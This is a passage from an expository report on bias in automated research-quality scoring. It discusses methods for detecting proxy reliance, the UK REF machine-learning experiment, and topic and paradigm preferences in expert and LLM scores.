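Averaging scores by department may reverse the direction of a result. Kousha and Thelwall found that men's papers had slightly higher citation rates in most fields, although earlier work with individual REF scores had found that citation-based scoring slightly favoured women. They suspect that the departmental averages caused the reversal. As a check, the study of stylistic features repeated its comparison on 500 articles in each of six fields, using Thelwall's own scores instead of departmental averages, and the machine's correlations were still higher.

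### Taking inputs away

Hiding part of the input is a more direct test. If a scorer gives the same scores with and without the authors' names, the names aren't affecting them. If the scores change, something in the hidden part mattered, but a full text or an abstract has many features, and this test can't tell which of them changed the scores.

A paper's topic and method can also carry information about its authors. Kousha and Thelwall withheld all author details from ChatGPT, which rules out a direct reaction to names, but men or women could still have an indirect advantage through differences in topic or method.

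The same thing happens when developers retrain a model without a feature. Suppose they remove the topic label from the topic scorer's inputs, but the topic can still be inferred from the keywords for 95% of papers. The scorer's agreement with the experts falls from 70% to 68%. Someone who saw only this small drop might conclude that the topic hardly mattered, although the scorer still relies on it entirely.

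The reverse test gives a scorer only the suspected proxy. Even if that scorer does as well as the one being tested, the one being tested may not rely on the proxy. The topic label alone produces 70% agreement, as much as the merit scorer achieves, although the merit scorer doesn't use the topic at all.

### Two models on the same papers

Two models can expose a bias without any expert scores. Call their average errors on topic t d₁(t) and d₂(t). Both models score the same papers, so the papers' true merit cancels out, and the average difference between their scores is

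d₁(t) − d₂(t)

If the difference between two models' scores changes from topic to topic, at least one model's errors must depend on the topic. Thelwall compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with Google's Gemma 3 27B and found that the difference did vary by topic. He applied the same reasoning to one model's scores for abstracts and for full texts. This test can't show which model is at fault, and two models that agree may share a bias.

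Models can differ in how widely they spread their scores, which complicates comparisons between them. Suppose papers on viruses deserve 3.4 on average and surveys deserve 2.6. One model gives exactly those scores, while another gives 3.2 and 2.8. The first seems to favour viruses compared with the second, but both put the topics in the same order, so the difference wouldn't affect a funder that uses only the ranking. Thelwall subtracted raw scores, and GPT-OSS-120B spread the journals' averages further apart than Gemma did. The difference in spread can't explain everything he found. For example, the word "prevalence" clearly went with low scores from Gemma but not from GPT-OSS-120B. Using percentile ranks instead of raw scores would have made the comparison cleaner.

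### Rewriting the same paper

All the tests so far leave some doubt about which feature caused a score. The way to find out is to change one feature of a paper, keep everything else the same, and score it again. Researchers call the new version a counterfactual rewrite. If R is the score, Y(1) the version with the feature and Y(0) the version without it, the effect of the feature is the average of

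R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))

over many papers. True merit cancels out here too, because both versions report the same research.

An LLM usually does the rewriting, and it tends to change more than the trait being tested. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this problem in reward models, which score chatbots' answers during training, and their solution is to rewrite twice. Suppose a cautious abstract with several typos scores 2.8. An LLM makes it sound confident but also corrects the typos, and the score rises to 3.3. The LLM then makes the new version cautious again, and the score falls to 3.1. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would put the effect of confidence at 0.5, but 0.3 of that came from correcting the typos. Comparing the two rewrites, which are both free of typos, gives the right answer, 0.2.

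The method assumes that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the feature. The first assumption would fail if the LLM deleted a real limitation whenever it made a text more confident.

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, also mainly compared two rewrites of each paper with each other, rather than a rewrite with the original. One model, Claude Opus 5, wrote both a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 machine learning conference papers, and LLM reviewers scored each version separately. The versions differed in their hedges, which weaken a claim ("may suggest"), and their boosters, which strengthen it ("clearly shows"). Later tests changed hedges and boosters separately to see which mattered more.

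Scores for the same paper vary between runs, so a single pair of scores is weak evidence. To measure this variation, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each model review ten papers ten times. They then counted how often each version scored higher across all the papers. Suppose that out of 100 papers, 60 tie, 30 score higher in the confident version and 10 score higher in the cautious one. If style had no effect, the 40 papers that didn't tie should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen only about once in 450 tries.

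A test like this can also miss a real effect, for instance if the rewrites are too subtle. Macharla Vasu and colleagues' second set of rewrites, which imitated native and non-native English, made little difference to the scores. To check that the test could detect a preference, they told three of the reviewers to weigh style heavily. The test then showed a clear preference for the native-sounding versions.

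The most difficult question is whether the content stayed the same. Automatic checks found the versions very similar to the originals in meaning and technical vocabulary. But "X causes Y" and "X may cause Y" are different claims, and a reviewer might reasonably be more impressed by the first. The cautious versions had the lowest factual consistency with the originals, and removing the hedging and boosting words closed only part of the gap. The experiment can show that wording affects scores, but the cautious versions had about nine times as many hedges as the originals, so the differences between ordinary papers may have a smaller effect.

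Rewriting works best for features that can be changed without changing the research, such as author names or sentence length. It is much less useful for testing topic, because nobody can turn a study of viruses into a survey of students and keep the same scientific content. Claims about topic bias therefore have to rely on the weaker tests.

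## Models trained on UK expert scores, and what they learned

Before the REF deleted its scores for individual articles, it let one research team train models on them. The team, at the University of Wolverhampton, was advising the UK's four higher education funding bodies on whether software could take over some of the panels' scoring. It published its results in a report to those bodies and then in a journal paper, *Predicting article quality scores with machine learning* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2023). The team's tests of trained models are still the most informative, because they compare predictions with the experts' scores for each article rather than with departmental averages. The models were right up to 72% of the time in the best fields but barely better than guessing in many others, and the team advised against using them.

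### Earlier attempts

Expert scores are usually confidential, so earlier researchers had little to train on. In 2015, statisticians at England's funding council tested whether 17 indicators, such as citation counts, could predict which REF 2014 outputs had received 4\*. According to Thelwall and colleagues, in every field, fewer than 70% of the outputs that an indicator marked as 4\* had received that score. Accuracy was this low even though the statisticians tested their predictions on the same data they had fitted them to, which normally makes predictions look more accurate.

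Computer science conferences are more open about their reviewing. Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018) collected 14,784 papers with accept or reject decisions for *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, but they inferred most of the rejections from the papers' absence from the major conferences. Their models used the words of each paper and 22 simple features, such as the length of the title and whether the abstract contained jargon like "deep" or "neural". For one 2017 machine learning conference, the best model predicted 65.3% of the decisions correctly, while rejecting every paper would have been correct 57.6% of the time. The test set contained only about 5% of the conference's 427 papers.

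PeerRead also shows that reviewers' overall recommendations can be almost unrelated to their scores for soundness. At the 2017 linguistics conference whose papers Verma's team later used, the correlation between the two was 0.01, compared with 0.59 for substance, meaning the amount of work in the paper, and 0.42 for clarity. These figures come from only 137 papers, whose authors had agreed to share them, and badly flawed papers may have been rare. Still, judging soundness would hardly have helped a model predict those recommendations.

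Because expert scores were scarce, Thelwall (2022), in *Can the quality of published academic journal articles be assessed*, predicted whether an article's journal was in the top, middle or bottom third of its field for citations. His models beat guessing in all 326 fields he tried. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022), a literature review written for the REF project, gives the accuracy of the two best methods as 46% and 45%, when guessing would get about a third right. The methods beat guessing partly by picking up journals' writing styles and usual topics, which is hardly a fault when the target is the journal itself. The REF scores made a better test possible, because REF assessors score the individual article and are told not to rely on the journal's citation rate.

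### The REF experiment

The REF supplied the 148,977 provisional scores in March 2022, and the team had to delete them before 10 May. About half were 3\* and a third were 4\*. The team merged 1\* with 2\*, since neither earns funding and 1\* was rare, so the models predicted one of three scores.

For its main results, the team dropped articles whose scores it expected to be hard to predict. It removed those without a record in Scopus, a large citation database, and those from 2019 and 2020, which had little time to attract citations. It also removed articles with very short abstracts, which were mostly letters, guidelines and other unusual formats. Removing duplicates as well left 84,966 articles. The published accuracy figures are therefore for a fairly favourable selection.

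The team tested three sets of inputs, each of which added something to the one before:

- **Citations and authors (9 inputs):** the article's citations, its page count, the readability of its abstract, the numbers of authors, institutions and countries, and three measures of the authors' publication and citation records.
- **Journal (10 inputs):** all of these plus the journal's average citation rate.
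- **Text (1,000 inputs):** all of these plus journal names and words and phrases of up to three words from the title, abstract and keywords.

There were hundreds of thousands of possible words and phrases, so the team used a chi-squared test to keep the ones that best separated high-scoring from low-scoring articles.

Citation counts need some adjustment, because a biology article typically attracts more citations than a mathematics article, and an old article more than a new one. For an article with *c* citations, the team used

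ln(1 + *c*) / (average of ln(1 + *c*) for the same field and year)

A score of 1 is average for the field and year. If that average is 2.0, an article with 19 citations gets ln(20) / 2.0, or about 1.5. The logarithm stops a few very highly cited articles from dominating the average.

The journal paper covers 32 algorithms: 13 methods for sorting articles into categories, a variant of each that takes the order of the scores into account, and six forms of regression. The team trained them on 10%, 25% or 50% of the articles in a field, tested them on the rest, and repeated this ten times with different random splits. Random forests and gradient boosting usually did best. Gradient boosting builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The team did not use deep learning, because it thought the fields had too few scored articles.

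### Accuracy by field

Always guessing the most common score was right between 42% and 59% of the time, depending on the field and year. The team therefore also reported how far each model closed the gap between guessing and perfection:

(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the accuracy of guessing. The best result was in chemistry, where the models were 72% accurate and closed 42% of the gap. This implies that guessing would have been right about 52% of the time, so all the citations, journal data and text together corrected about 20 scores in every 100.

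When trained on half the articles, the best models were 65% to 72% accurate in eight fields: clinical medicine, public health, agriculture and veterinary science, earth sciences, chemistry, physics, mathematics and economics. The correlations with the experts' scores show more clearly how much the fields differed.

| Field | Articles | Correlation with expert scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 7,274 | 0.56 |
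| Economics | 1,083 | 0.51 |
| Biological sciences | 4,728 | 0.51 |
| Chemistry | 2,314 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | 3,159 | 0.33 |
| Engineering | 12,511 | 0.27 |
| Education | 2,081 | 0.26 |
| Law | 1,166 | 0.10 |
| Philosophy | 426 | 0.07 |
| Art and design | 665 | 0.03 |

The list of eight fields includes mathematics but not biology, although the correlation was much higher in biology. This is because guessing already works better in mathematics. Any report of a scorer's accuracy should therefore also give the baseline accuracy from guessing.

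A shortage of training data explains some of the poor results in the arts and humanities, where researchers often publish books instead of articles. It can't explain the poor results in engineering, which had more articles than any other field. Thelwall and colleagues also point to differences between fields in how well citations reflect quality and how far experts agree on what good research is. In much of medicine and physical science, researchers cite the work they build on, so citations partly reflect an article's influence, but a historian may cite a source, a scholar they disagree with, or something that happened to inspire them. High-energy physicists broadly agree on what counts as good work, while agreement is probably much weaker in most of the arts and humanities.

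It is hard to say how close 72% is to the best possible result. Co-authors at different universities often submitted the same article, but most panels seem to have made sure the copies got the same score. The archaeology panel apparently did not, and its scores for duplicates agreed 86.4% of the time. The team used this figure, which comes from only 44 articles, as its estimate of human agreement, but called it weak. When panels in different fields scored the same article, they agreed 58.9% of the time, though they may have applied different criteria. The models' best result is between these two figures.

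### The 3,688 easiest articles

The team also tried to find a smaller group of articles that a model could score reliably. Its most successful method was active learning, in which experts would score a random 10% of the articles in a field and the team would train a model on those scores. The experts would then score the 10% of articles with the least certain predictions, and the team would retrain the model. They would repeat these two steps until the predictions for the remaining articles were at least 85% accurate, roughly the level of the archaeology estimate.

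Only seven fields reached 85% before the experts had scored everything. The models could replace expert scoring for 30% of the eligible articles in chemistry, 20% in clinical medicine, and 10% in each of the other five fields. This totals 3,688 articles, about 2.5% of all the journal articles supplied.

A very predictable article, according to the report, might be highly cited, appear in a leading journal, come from a large international team with a good record, and mention a respected method such as a randomised controlled trial. It would probably get 4\*. At the other extreme is an uncited article by a single new author in a little-cited journal, with no recognised method. In both cases all the proxies suggest a similar score, so the prediction is likely to be right. But participants in the project's focus groups pointed out that an expert could score such articles quickly anyway. Selecting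 predictable articles raises the accuracy without making the model any better at recognising a good article in an obscure journal.

Predictions look much better when they are added up by university. In clinical medicine, the correlation between universities' predicted and actual total scores was 0.998. It was this high mostly because universities differ in size. A university that submits 500 articles will have a higher total than one that submits 20, almost regardless of the articles' quality. For average scores, the correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.91 in the 12 fields the team examined most closely, and the team called the remaining errors unacceptable because of how much money they still moved between universities.

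### What the words added

Apart from some names of methods, almost all the inputs to these trained models are proxies for quality, which strongly suggests that the models measure proxies rather than quality. Thelwall and colleagues say they were testing whether a machine could guess scores well enough to be useful, not whether it could understand research.

The text was the input most likely to contain something about the research itself, but adding it improved accuracy only slightly in most fields. In chemistry, the models were most accurate with only the nine citation and author inputs. The team concluded that the models mainly used the text to recognise the house style of prestigious journals, and in some fields the names of standard methods.

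The evidence for this comes from chi-squared tests of words and phrases, this time against the experts' scores. Across all fields, most of the terms most strongly associated with scores reflected style. "We" appeared in over 72% of 4\* articles but in under 44% of those with 1\* or 2\*. Among articles with a Scopus record, about 2.3 scored 4\* for each one that scored 1\* or 2\*. If the percentages for "we" apply to them, the ratio was about 3.8 for articles that used the word and 1.1 for those that didn't. Using "we" therefore helps predict an article's score, although nobody thinks it makes the research better.

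Some of that difference arises because scientists write "we" more often than historians do, and their articles tended to score higher. But the difference also appeared within most fields. The table gives examples from the four main panels, each of which oversees a group of fields.

| Main panel | More common in high-scoring articles | More common in low-scoring articles |
|---|---|---|
| A: medicine and life sciences | "here we", "randomly assigned", "is registered" | "were", "interviews" |
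| B: physical sciences, engineering and mathematics | "here we", "we show that" | "was", "paper", "study" |
| C: social sciences | "we", "we develop" | "interviews", "in higher education" |
| D: arts and humanities | "we show", "syntactic" | "students", "narrative" |

Abstracts in some prestigious science journals often introduce results with "Here we show". The word "funding" was associated with high scores on Panel A at least partly because the *Lancet* journals print funding details in their abstracts. The journals' styles were still detectable even though the team had written rules to strip copyright notices, section headings and other standard text from the abstracts.

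These tests show which words correlated with the experts' scores, and so what a model could have learned, but not how much weight any model gave to each word. Counterfactual rewrites could have shown that.

The names of methods are a better sign. A randomised trial usually gives stronger evidence about a treatment than a study without random assignment, so a model that gives credit for "randomly assigned" is using something relevant to rigour, though it can't detect whether the researchers randomised properly. Terms for qualitative methods, such as "interviews", tended to go with low scores, and a model would learn this whether the studies were weak or the assessors undervalued them.

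Recognising a journal's house style helps a model predict an article's score only to the extent that articles in the same journal get similar scores. Two articles from the same journal had the same score 48.7% of the time, while two articles chosen at random from the whole collection would match slightly under 40% of the time. In economics, articles from the same journal matched 67% of the time. No journal with more than 50 articles had the same score for over 90% of them, so a scorer that relies on the journal will misjudge some articles even in the most famous journals.

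### What was missing from the inputs

To understand the errors, the team read 500 articles from the five most predictable fields for which a model had made a confident but incorrect prediction. The team members were not experts in those fields and could seldom be sure why the panel had disagreed with the model, so their explanations are only suggestions.

One problem was how to measure the size of an article's contribution. The team added page counts to help, but the relationship between length and score varied by field. In clinical medicine, five-page articles were the most likely to get 4\*, apparently because some prestigious journals set strict limits and put the details in supplementary files. In public health, longer articles tended to do better. A condensed account of a major trial can also have the same page count as a preliminary result with little in it.

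The models also had no direct information about significance. Large medical trials in prestigious journals sometimes got only 3\*, perhaps because the results were negative or the methods routine. Ethical guidelines written by a big committee can attract many citations even if a panel doesn't regard them as a substantial research contribution. Good work on medical ethics may get few citations because few people work on the subject.

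Rigour was harder still, because it depends on details of method. The report gives the hypothetical example of an experiment on bricks that used a type of oven already known to be unsuitable for bricks with traces of organic matter. An expert might notice the mistake, but it wouldn't change any of the models' inputs.

The team also tried using the full text, but only by adding counts of words, characters, figures and tables for the 36,790 articles with usable files. Accuracy fell slightly, probably because there were fewer articles to train on and many files contained stray text or were the wrong document. This result doesn't show that full text is useless, because these counts don't capture a paper's content.

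Some of the errors may have come from the experts' scores. One suggestion in the focus groups was that assessors with several borderline articles from the same university might round some up and others down at random, to give the university the right overall result. No model could predict which articles they would round up. In fields with rival schools of thought, a panel drawn from one school could mark down the other's work. Thelwall and colleagues warn that a model would learn and repeat the panel's prejudices.

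### Old models on new articles

A model that stayed accurate from one REF to the next could save a lot of reviewing. To see whether models last that long, the team trained them on articles from 2014 and tested them on articles from later years. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell a little for two to four years, then clearly dropped.

Part of the drop occurred because the newest articles had few citations. The smaller decline before that probably has other causes, such as changes in journals, topics and standard methods. The team gives the example of "Covid-19", which might indicate highly valued research in 2020 but outdated research by the next REF. The experts' standards, or the articles they receive, can also change. For example, the number of 4\* journal articles rose by 60% between REF 2014 and REF 2021.

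One would expect this from a model that relies on proxies. A well-designed experiment in 2014 would still be well designed in 2020, but the words and journals that went with high scores in 2014 might not in 2020. Each new REF would therefore need its own models, and experts would first have to score thousands of articles as training data.

### Why the team advised against using the predictions

The report considers four ways to use the models. The simplest was to have experts score half of the older articles in the most predictable fields and let a model score the rest, which would have covered 12,639 articles. The team ruled this out because of the errors for individual articles and the effect on universities. Two other options used only the models' most reliable predictions, but both saved little work and required the panels to review in stages. Panel chairs disliked this because assessors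 plan their year around receiving all their articles at the start.

Most focus group members preferred the fourth option, in which panels could see the predictions late in the process and use them to settle difficult cases, although it saved no time. The team also considered this option the best of the four but recommended only a pilot alongside the next REF. It cited the extra administration, the small benefits, and the harm that might come from rewarding journals and other inputs that universities could manipulate.

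I think this was the right decision, although the models had some use. The team compared them with a much simpler way of saving time, in which experts score a random half of a large university's articles and each score counts twice. In clinical medicine, the model would probably have distorted large universities' results less than sampling. But a model's errors tend to affect good work that lacks the usual signs of success, whereas random sampling doesn't favour any type of research on average.

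### From trained models to LLM scorers

Thelwall and colleagues thought that a much better scorer would need clean full texts, millions of peer reviews and something like a scientist's knowledge of the field. In October 2022 they called this a distant goal, and said that automatically detecting serious problems with rigour was "currently inconceivable". ChatGPT came out the next month, and by 2026 AI reviewers were criticising papers' methods in detail. In King and Worthington's study, AI reviewers were wrong in a smaller share of their claims than human reviewers were.

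Research on scoring, including much of the work by Thelwall and his co-authors, has since largely moved to LLMs. An LLM doesn't need citations, so it can assess an article on the day it appears. It also works in fields with too few articles to train a model. But an LLM may also respond to the phrase "here we show" in an abstract, and researchers have no list of inputs that would reveal this.

Nobody can say exactly how much better LLMs are than the trained models at predicting REF scores. The trained models' correlations, up to 0.56, are with the scores of individual articles, while most of the LLM correlations are with departmental averages. A fair comparison would need both to score the same articles and be tested against the same individual REF scores, but the team had to delete those scores more than six months before ChatGPT's release.

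## Topic and method: which subjects score high whatever the quality

Trained models copy experts' scores, and LLMs have probably learned from a great deal of expert criticism, so machines may score certain topics higher because experts did. The REF panels scored some topics and methods higher than others. LLM scorers show some similar patterns, and the quality of the research can't explain all of them.

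### What REF assessors scored high and low

Before the Wolverhampton team deleted the REF 2021 scores, it also used them to study the panels. In *Terms in journal articles associating with high quality*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022) tested words and phrases from 122,331 articles for links to high or low scores, separately in each field. They then sorted the terms with the strongest links into style, method and topic.

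In earth sciences, the words "climate", "ocean" and "warming" were associated with high scores. "UK" was associated with low scores in both earth sciences and geography. The REF's scale, which runs from "recognised nationally" to "world-leading", may encourage this. Those labels describe the standing of the work, but an assessor may find it hard to call a study of one British river world-leading.

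Experiments and proofs scored well in the physical sciences and mathematics, as did randomised, double-blind trials in medicine. Qualitative research scored low in several health fields, in engineering and in social work. Articles that mentioned students tended to score low on three of the four main panels, though not in education.

In 13 of the 34 fields, including law, sociology and all ten arts and humanities fields, no term was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Many of these fields are small (classics had 111 articles), so the tests could have missed even large differences.

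Thelwall and colleagues offer three explanations for the low scores of qualitative and educational research:

- **The researchers may be less competent on average.** The REF may have pushed people who mainly teach into publishing about education, where they compete with colleagues who have more time for research.
- **World-leading work of this kind may be harder to produce.** The team read abstracts from nursing and related fields that mentioned "themes". These studies had small samples and modest recommendations, such as support designed for fathers, which makes it difficult to claim worldwide importance.
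- **The assessors may not value it.** Quantitative researchers sometimes dismiss qualitative studies for having few participants, and critics have questioned whether REF assessors know enough about educational research.

The scores fit all three explanations. In the earlier formula, s = q + b + e, the merit of the work (q) is lower under the first two explanations and the experts' shared leaning towards it (b) is lower under the third, but the panels recorded only the total (s). The exception for the field of education doesn't help us choose between them either. Education specialists wrote most of the articles in that field and education specialists assessed them, so either better research or more sympathetic assessors would produce the exception. Nearly every article in the field is also about education, so a word like "students" hardly distinguishes one from another.

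The words "qualitative" and "themes" may also be more common in weaker studies, because experienced qualitative researchers may name a specific method instead.

### Experts' preferences change

Experts' topic preferences can also shift within two years. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, from 2021 to 2026. Acceptance rates ranged from 18.3% for papers on recognition to 46.0% for papers on radiance fields, a way of reconstructing 3D scenes from images. The acceptance rate for papers on graphs and geometry fell from 4.9 percentage points above the conference average in 2024 to 5.9 below it in 2026. A model trained on the 2024 decisions would have learned a preference for these papers that had reversed by 2026.

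Topic also affected acceptance among papers with the same average reviewer score. At a score of about 5, the conference accepted 52.6% of papers in the five most successful topics and 6.6% in the five least successful. This comparison exaggerates the effect because it uses only the extremes of 55 topics, with perhaps 80 papers each. Luck alone would produce a gap of nearly 20 points between those extremes. In 2026, the typical gap between two topics at that score was about 6 points.

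Xu and colleagues point out that these gaps may be justified, because the area chairs, who make the decisions, may be correcting for lenient reviewers in some topics or using information from the written reviews. But a model trained on the scores would learn different topic preferences from one trained on the decisions, and it is impossible to tell from these data which would be fairer.

### Viruses and questionnaires

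Thelwall's word tests, described earlier, provide some of the most detailed evidence on LLMs. They covered 73,489 health and life sciences articles published between 2020 and 2023 in 15 large MDPI journals. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B each used the REF criteria to score every article from its title and abstract, and again from its full text.

The table shows how many articles in the higher- and lower-scoring halves contained each word in the title or abstract. For these scores, the models saw only the title and abstract.

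| Word | GPT-OSS-120B: higher half | GPT-OSS-120B: lower half | Gemma 3 27B: higher half | Gemma 3 27B: lower half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| virus | 8.7% | 3.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% |
| gene | 13.6% | 7.4% | 13.1% | 7.5% |
| cell | 17.5% | 11.5% | 17.6% | 10.9% |
| mice | 6.2% | 2.8% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| hospital | 2.4% | 5.6% | 2.3% | 6.0% |
| cross-sectional | 2.3% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 6.1% |

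The word "students" appeared in 0.4% of the articles that GPT-OSS-120B scored in the upper half and 1.8% of those it scored in the lower half. Percentages like these imply that about three-quarters of the articles that mentioned a virus scored in the upper half, compared with about a quarter of those that mentioned a questionnaire and a fifth of those that mentioned students. Both models generally scored research on molecules and cells above research on people.

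From titles and abstracts, GPT-OSS-120B's journal averages ranged from 2.21 for *Medicina* to 2.69 for *Viruses*, a difference of almost half a star. Gemma's ranged from 2.46 to 2.84.

*Viruses* may simply be a more selective journal, and the tests within single journals partly support this. "Virus" was associated with high scores from GPT-OSS-120B in only one journal and "viruses" in two, although the other journals may have published too few virus papers for a clear result. The pattern for clinical research appeared in more journals. "Patients" was associated with low scores in six journals and "hospital" in five, while "gene" and "mice" were associated with high scores in four each.

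The lists for single journals also suggest that some of the difference is deserved. "Adjusted", "regression" and "national" were associated with high scores in four journals each, and "longitudinal" in two. "Retrospective" was associated with low scores in six, "pilot" in four and "single-center" in three. A national study that follows people over time usually gives better evidence than a pilot study at one hospital, so GPT-OSS-120B may have scored many patient studies low because their designs were weak. "Interviews", "qualitative" and "thematic" were associated with high scores in one journal each, so the model doesn't simply repeat the REF panels' low marks for qualitative research.

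### What the disagreements establish

Thelwall had no expert scores for these articles, so his evidence of bias comes from the test described earlier, which checks whether the gap between two models' scores changes with the topic.

The gap between GPT-OSS-120B's and Gemma's scores varied with topic and method. The word "virus" appeared in 7.6% of the articles that GPT-OSS-120B scored relatively higher, and in 4.6% of the others. Gemma gave relatively higher scores to articles on machine learning and to randomised trials. Thelwall suggests that the models may have been trained on different amounts of research on each subject, or that their developers' later tuning may have made one of them give more weight to rigour.

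The difference between the models is fairly small for whole journals. GPT-OSS-120B's average was 0.15 below Gemma's for *Viruses* and 0.29 below it for *Diagnostics*, so the models' gaps between the two journals differ by 0.14. Some of that difference arises because GPT-OSS-120B spreads the journals' averages about 25% more widely. Putting both models on the same scale reduces it to about 0.10.

The journals' average scores correlated at 0.93 or higher across both models and both types of input. The models' shared preferences could reflect merit or a common bias.

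A similar comparison uses the same article and the same model, but scores the abstract and the full text separately. "Patients" appeared in 31.9% of the articles that Gemma scored relatively higher from the abstract, and in 22.2% of those it scored relatively higher from the full text. "Soil" was less common in the abstract group (2.8%) than in the full-text group (5.3%).

The shift in a topic's average score between abstracts and full texts suggests a topic bias in at least one type of input. A single article's score may reasonably change, since the full text contains more information. But if patient studies regularly seemed better in the abstract than in full, a good assessor would learn to allow for this, and the topic's average would stay about the same. Institutions may choose abstracts because they take less processing and the resulting scores match experts' about as well, but that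 choice also affects which topics gain.

### Evidence from other fields

Clinical medicine was the only field in which Thelwall and Yaghi did not find that ChatGPT could detect quality. With a larger sample, Thelwall, Jiang and Bath (2025), in *Estimating the quality of published medical research with ChatGPT*, found a positive correlation overall. But relative to departments' REF averages, a rough measure of expert judgment, ChatGPT-4o-mini still scored genetics and other theoretical biology higher than studies of patients.

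Thelwall suggests this is because biology papers tend to claim something new, whereas good clinical research is often deliberately conservative. A trial that repeats an established design may be rigorous and help many patients, but it won't do well on originality, the REF's other criterion. The REF panel apparently didn't mark trials down for this, since words like "randomly assigned" were associated with high scores from the panel. The comparison relies on departmental averages, though, so differences between departments could explain part of the gap.

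The evidence from other fields is weaker because it includes no expert scores. *Evaluating the quality of tourism research using ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Nunkoo, 2025) found that articles with theories and advanced statistics scored higher and surveys scored lower, which matched their citation rates. A similar study of library and information science found much the same, and even in that field, articles about libraries tended to score low.

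LLM reviewers may also penalise papers about problems such as bias, risk and attacks on AI systems. In a simulation in *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one LLM reviewed 100 machine learning papers written by people, and another revised the unsuccessful ones in response to the reviewer's comments. After five rounds of revision, 5% of the papers still hadn't passed, although human reviewers had given them about 5 out of 10 and ICLR had accepted one. Low-scoring papers in the simulation were disproportionately about such problems.

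Li and colleagues conclude that negative framing, rather than the topic itself, may cause the penalty, but the evidence comes from very few papers. When an LLM wrote the papers, those with more of these negative words in the abstract tended to score higher, and the abstracts stayed positive in tone.

### Prompts that take sides

An LLM scorer's instructions can also create a preference. Sociology has several competing paradigms, or sets of beliefs about what counts as knowledge and how to study it. For example, positivists look for measurable regularities in social life, while interpretivists think no neutral standpoint exists. In *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?*, Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda (2025) tested whether a prompt could make ChatGPT-4o-mini favour one paradigm.

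In their first study, ChatGPT 5 proposed eight pairs of competing paradigms and wrote the database searches that found 1,490 articles. ChatGPT-4o-mini then scored each article under five prompts. One was neutral, and the other four were instructions to follow either the article's paradigm or its rival, with or without opposing the other. Articles from 14 of the 16 paradigms got their lowest average score under the prompt to follow the rival paradigm and oppose their own.

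However, a manual check of 200 articles found that only 66% belonged to the intended paradigm. The team repeated the test with five better-defined pairs and 3,940 articles, and 87% of a sample belonged to the intended paradigm. The new prompts told the model what it believed without naming the paradigm, and the more partisan version added which belief it should "attach less value to". The partisan prompt from the opposing side produced the lowest average score for seven of the ten paradigms. The largest effect was on interpretivist research, whose scores fell a lot when the prompt expressed positivist beliefs.

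With the neutral prompt, most of the competing paradigms in the first study got similar scores, so the results don't show that ChatGPT already favours one side. Telling the model to follow an article's own paradigm made little difference. Scores fell when the prompt told the model to take the opposing side. Its written reports never seemed to give the paradigm as the reason for a low score, so someone who read only the report couldn't notice the bias.

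A funder is unlikely to write such a blunt prompt, but it could build similar beliefs into its criteria without noticing. Thelwall and colleagues point out that rigour can be interpreted as reproducibility and the removal of subjectivity, which suits positivists, or as including researchers' reflection on their own role, which suits interpretivists. The REF guidelines are vague enough to allow both interpretations. The experiments didn't test such subtle differences in wording, so the effect could be much smaller.

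### From topics to people

A scorer that never sees an applicant's name can still disadvantage a group if its members tend to work on topics that the scorer marks down. If d(t) is the scorer's average error for topic t, the resulting gap between the average scores of groups 1 and 2 is

Σ [P₁(t) − P₂(t)] × d(t)

where P₁(t) and P₂(t) are the shares of each group's applications on that topic, and the sum covers all topics.

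The best-known evidence that topics matter in this way comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards*, Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues (2019) analysed 157,549 applications for the NIH's R01 research grants from 2011 to 2015. The NIH funded 10.7% of applications from Black scientists and 17.7% of those from white scientists. Software sorted the applications into 150 topics by wording, and award rates ranged from 7.5% for a topic about fertility and the ovaries to 28.7% for one about smell.

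Eight topics accounted for 37.5% of Black scientists' applications, and six of the eight had award rates significantly below average. These applications often dealt with health disparities and patient-focused interventions. White applicants also did worse on these topics, but Black applicants succeeded less often than white applicants on both the more and the less successful topics.

The study's finding that topic choice explains over 20% of the funding gap applies only to applications that a review panel discussed, though people often quote it as if it covered the whole gap. Reviewers discuss only about half of all applications, and choosing which ones to discuss contributed more to the gap than any other stage. Controlling for topic at that stage reduced the difference only from 8.6 to 8.2 percentage points.

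*Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* (Lauer, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) found that reviewers treated topics common in Black scientists' applications much like other topics. It reanalyzed 96,697 first-time applications from the data used by Hoppe and colleagues, whose study Lauer had also worked on. Reviewers discussed 47.2% of applications on the 15 topics that made up half of Black scientists' applications, and 45.8% of the rest. The median scores were 40 and 39, respectively, on a scale from 10 (best) to 90. These results point to a different cause from the one Hoppe and colleagues proposed, which was that reviewers preferred some topics to others.

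The NIH still funded a smaller share of them, 8.2% compared with 8.8%, because they more often went to NIH institutes that fund a smaller share of their applications. Each institute has its own budget and priorities. After Lauer and colleagues accounted for each institute's award rate, the disadvantage for these topics disappeared. Most of the racial gap remained, so neither topics nor institutes' budgets explain most of it.

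A scorer trained on past awards could learn to give low scores to research on health disparities, although the reviewers had rated it about as highly as other research and the institutes had less money for the applications they received. Removing the applicants' race from the data wouldn't prevent this.

In the reanalysis, about 50% of Black scientists' applications were on the 15 topics, compared with about 25% of everyone else's. By the formula, a scorer that wrongly marked those topics down by 0.4 points would create an average gap of about 0.1 points between the two groups.

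*Intersectional inequalities in science* reviews evidence that women are more likely than men to include female subjects in medical research. A scorer that undervalued research on women's health would therefore probably disadvantage female researchers too.

### When a topic deserves a higher score

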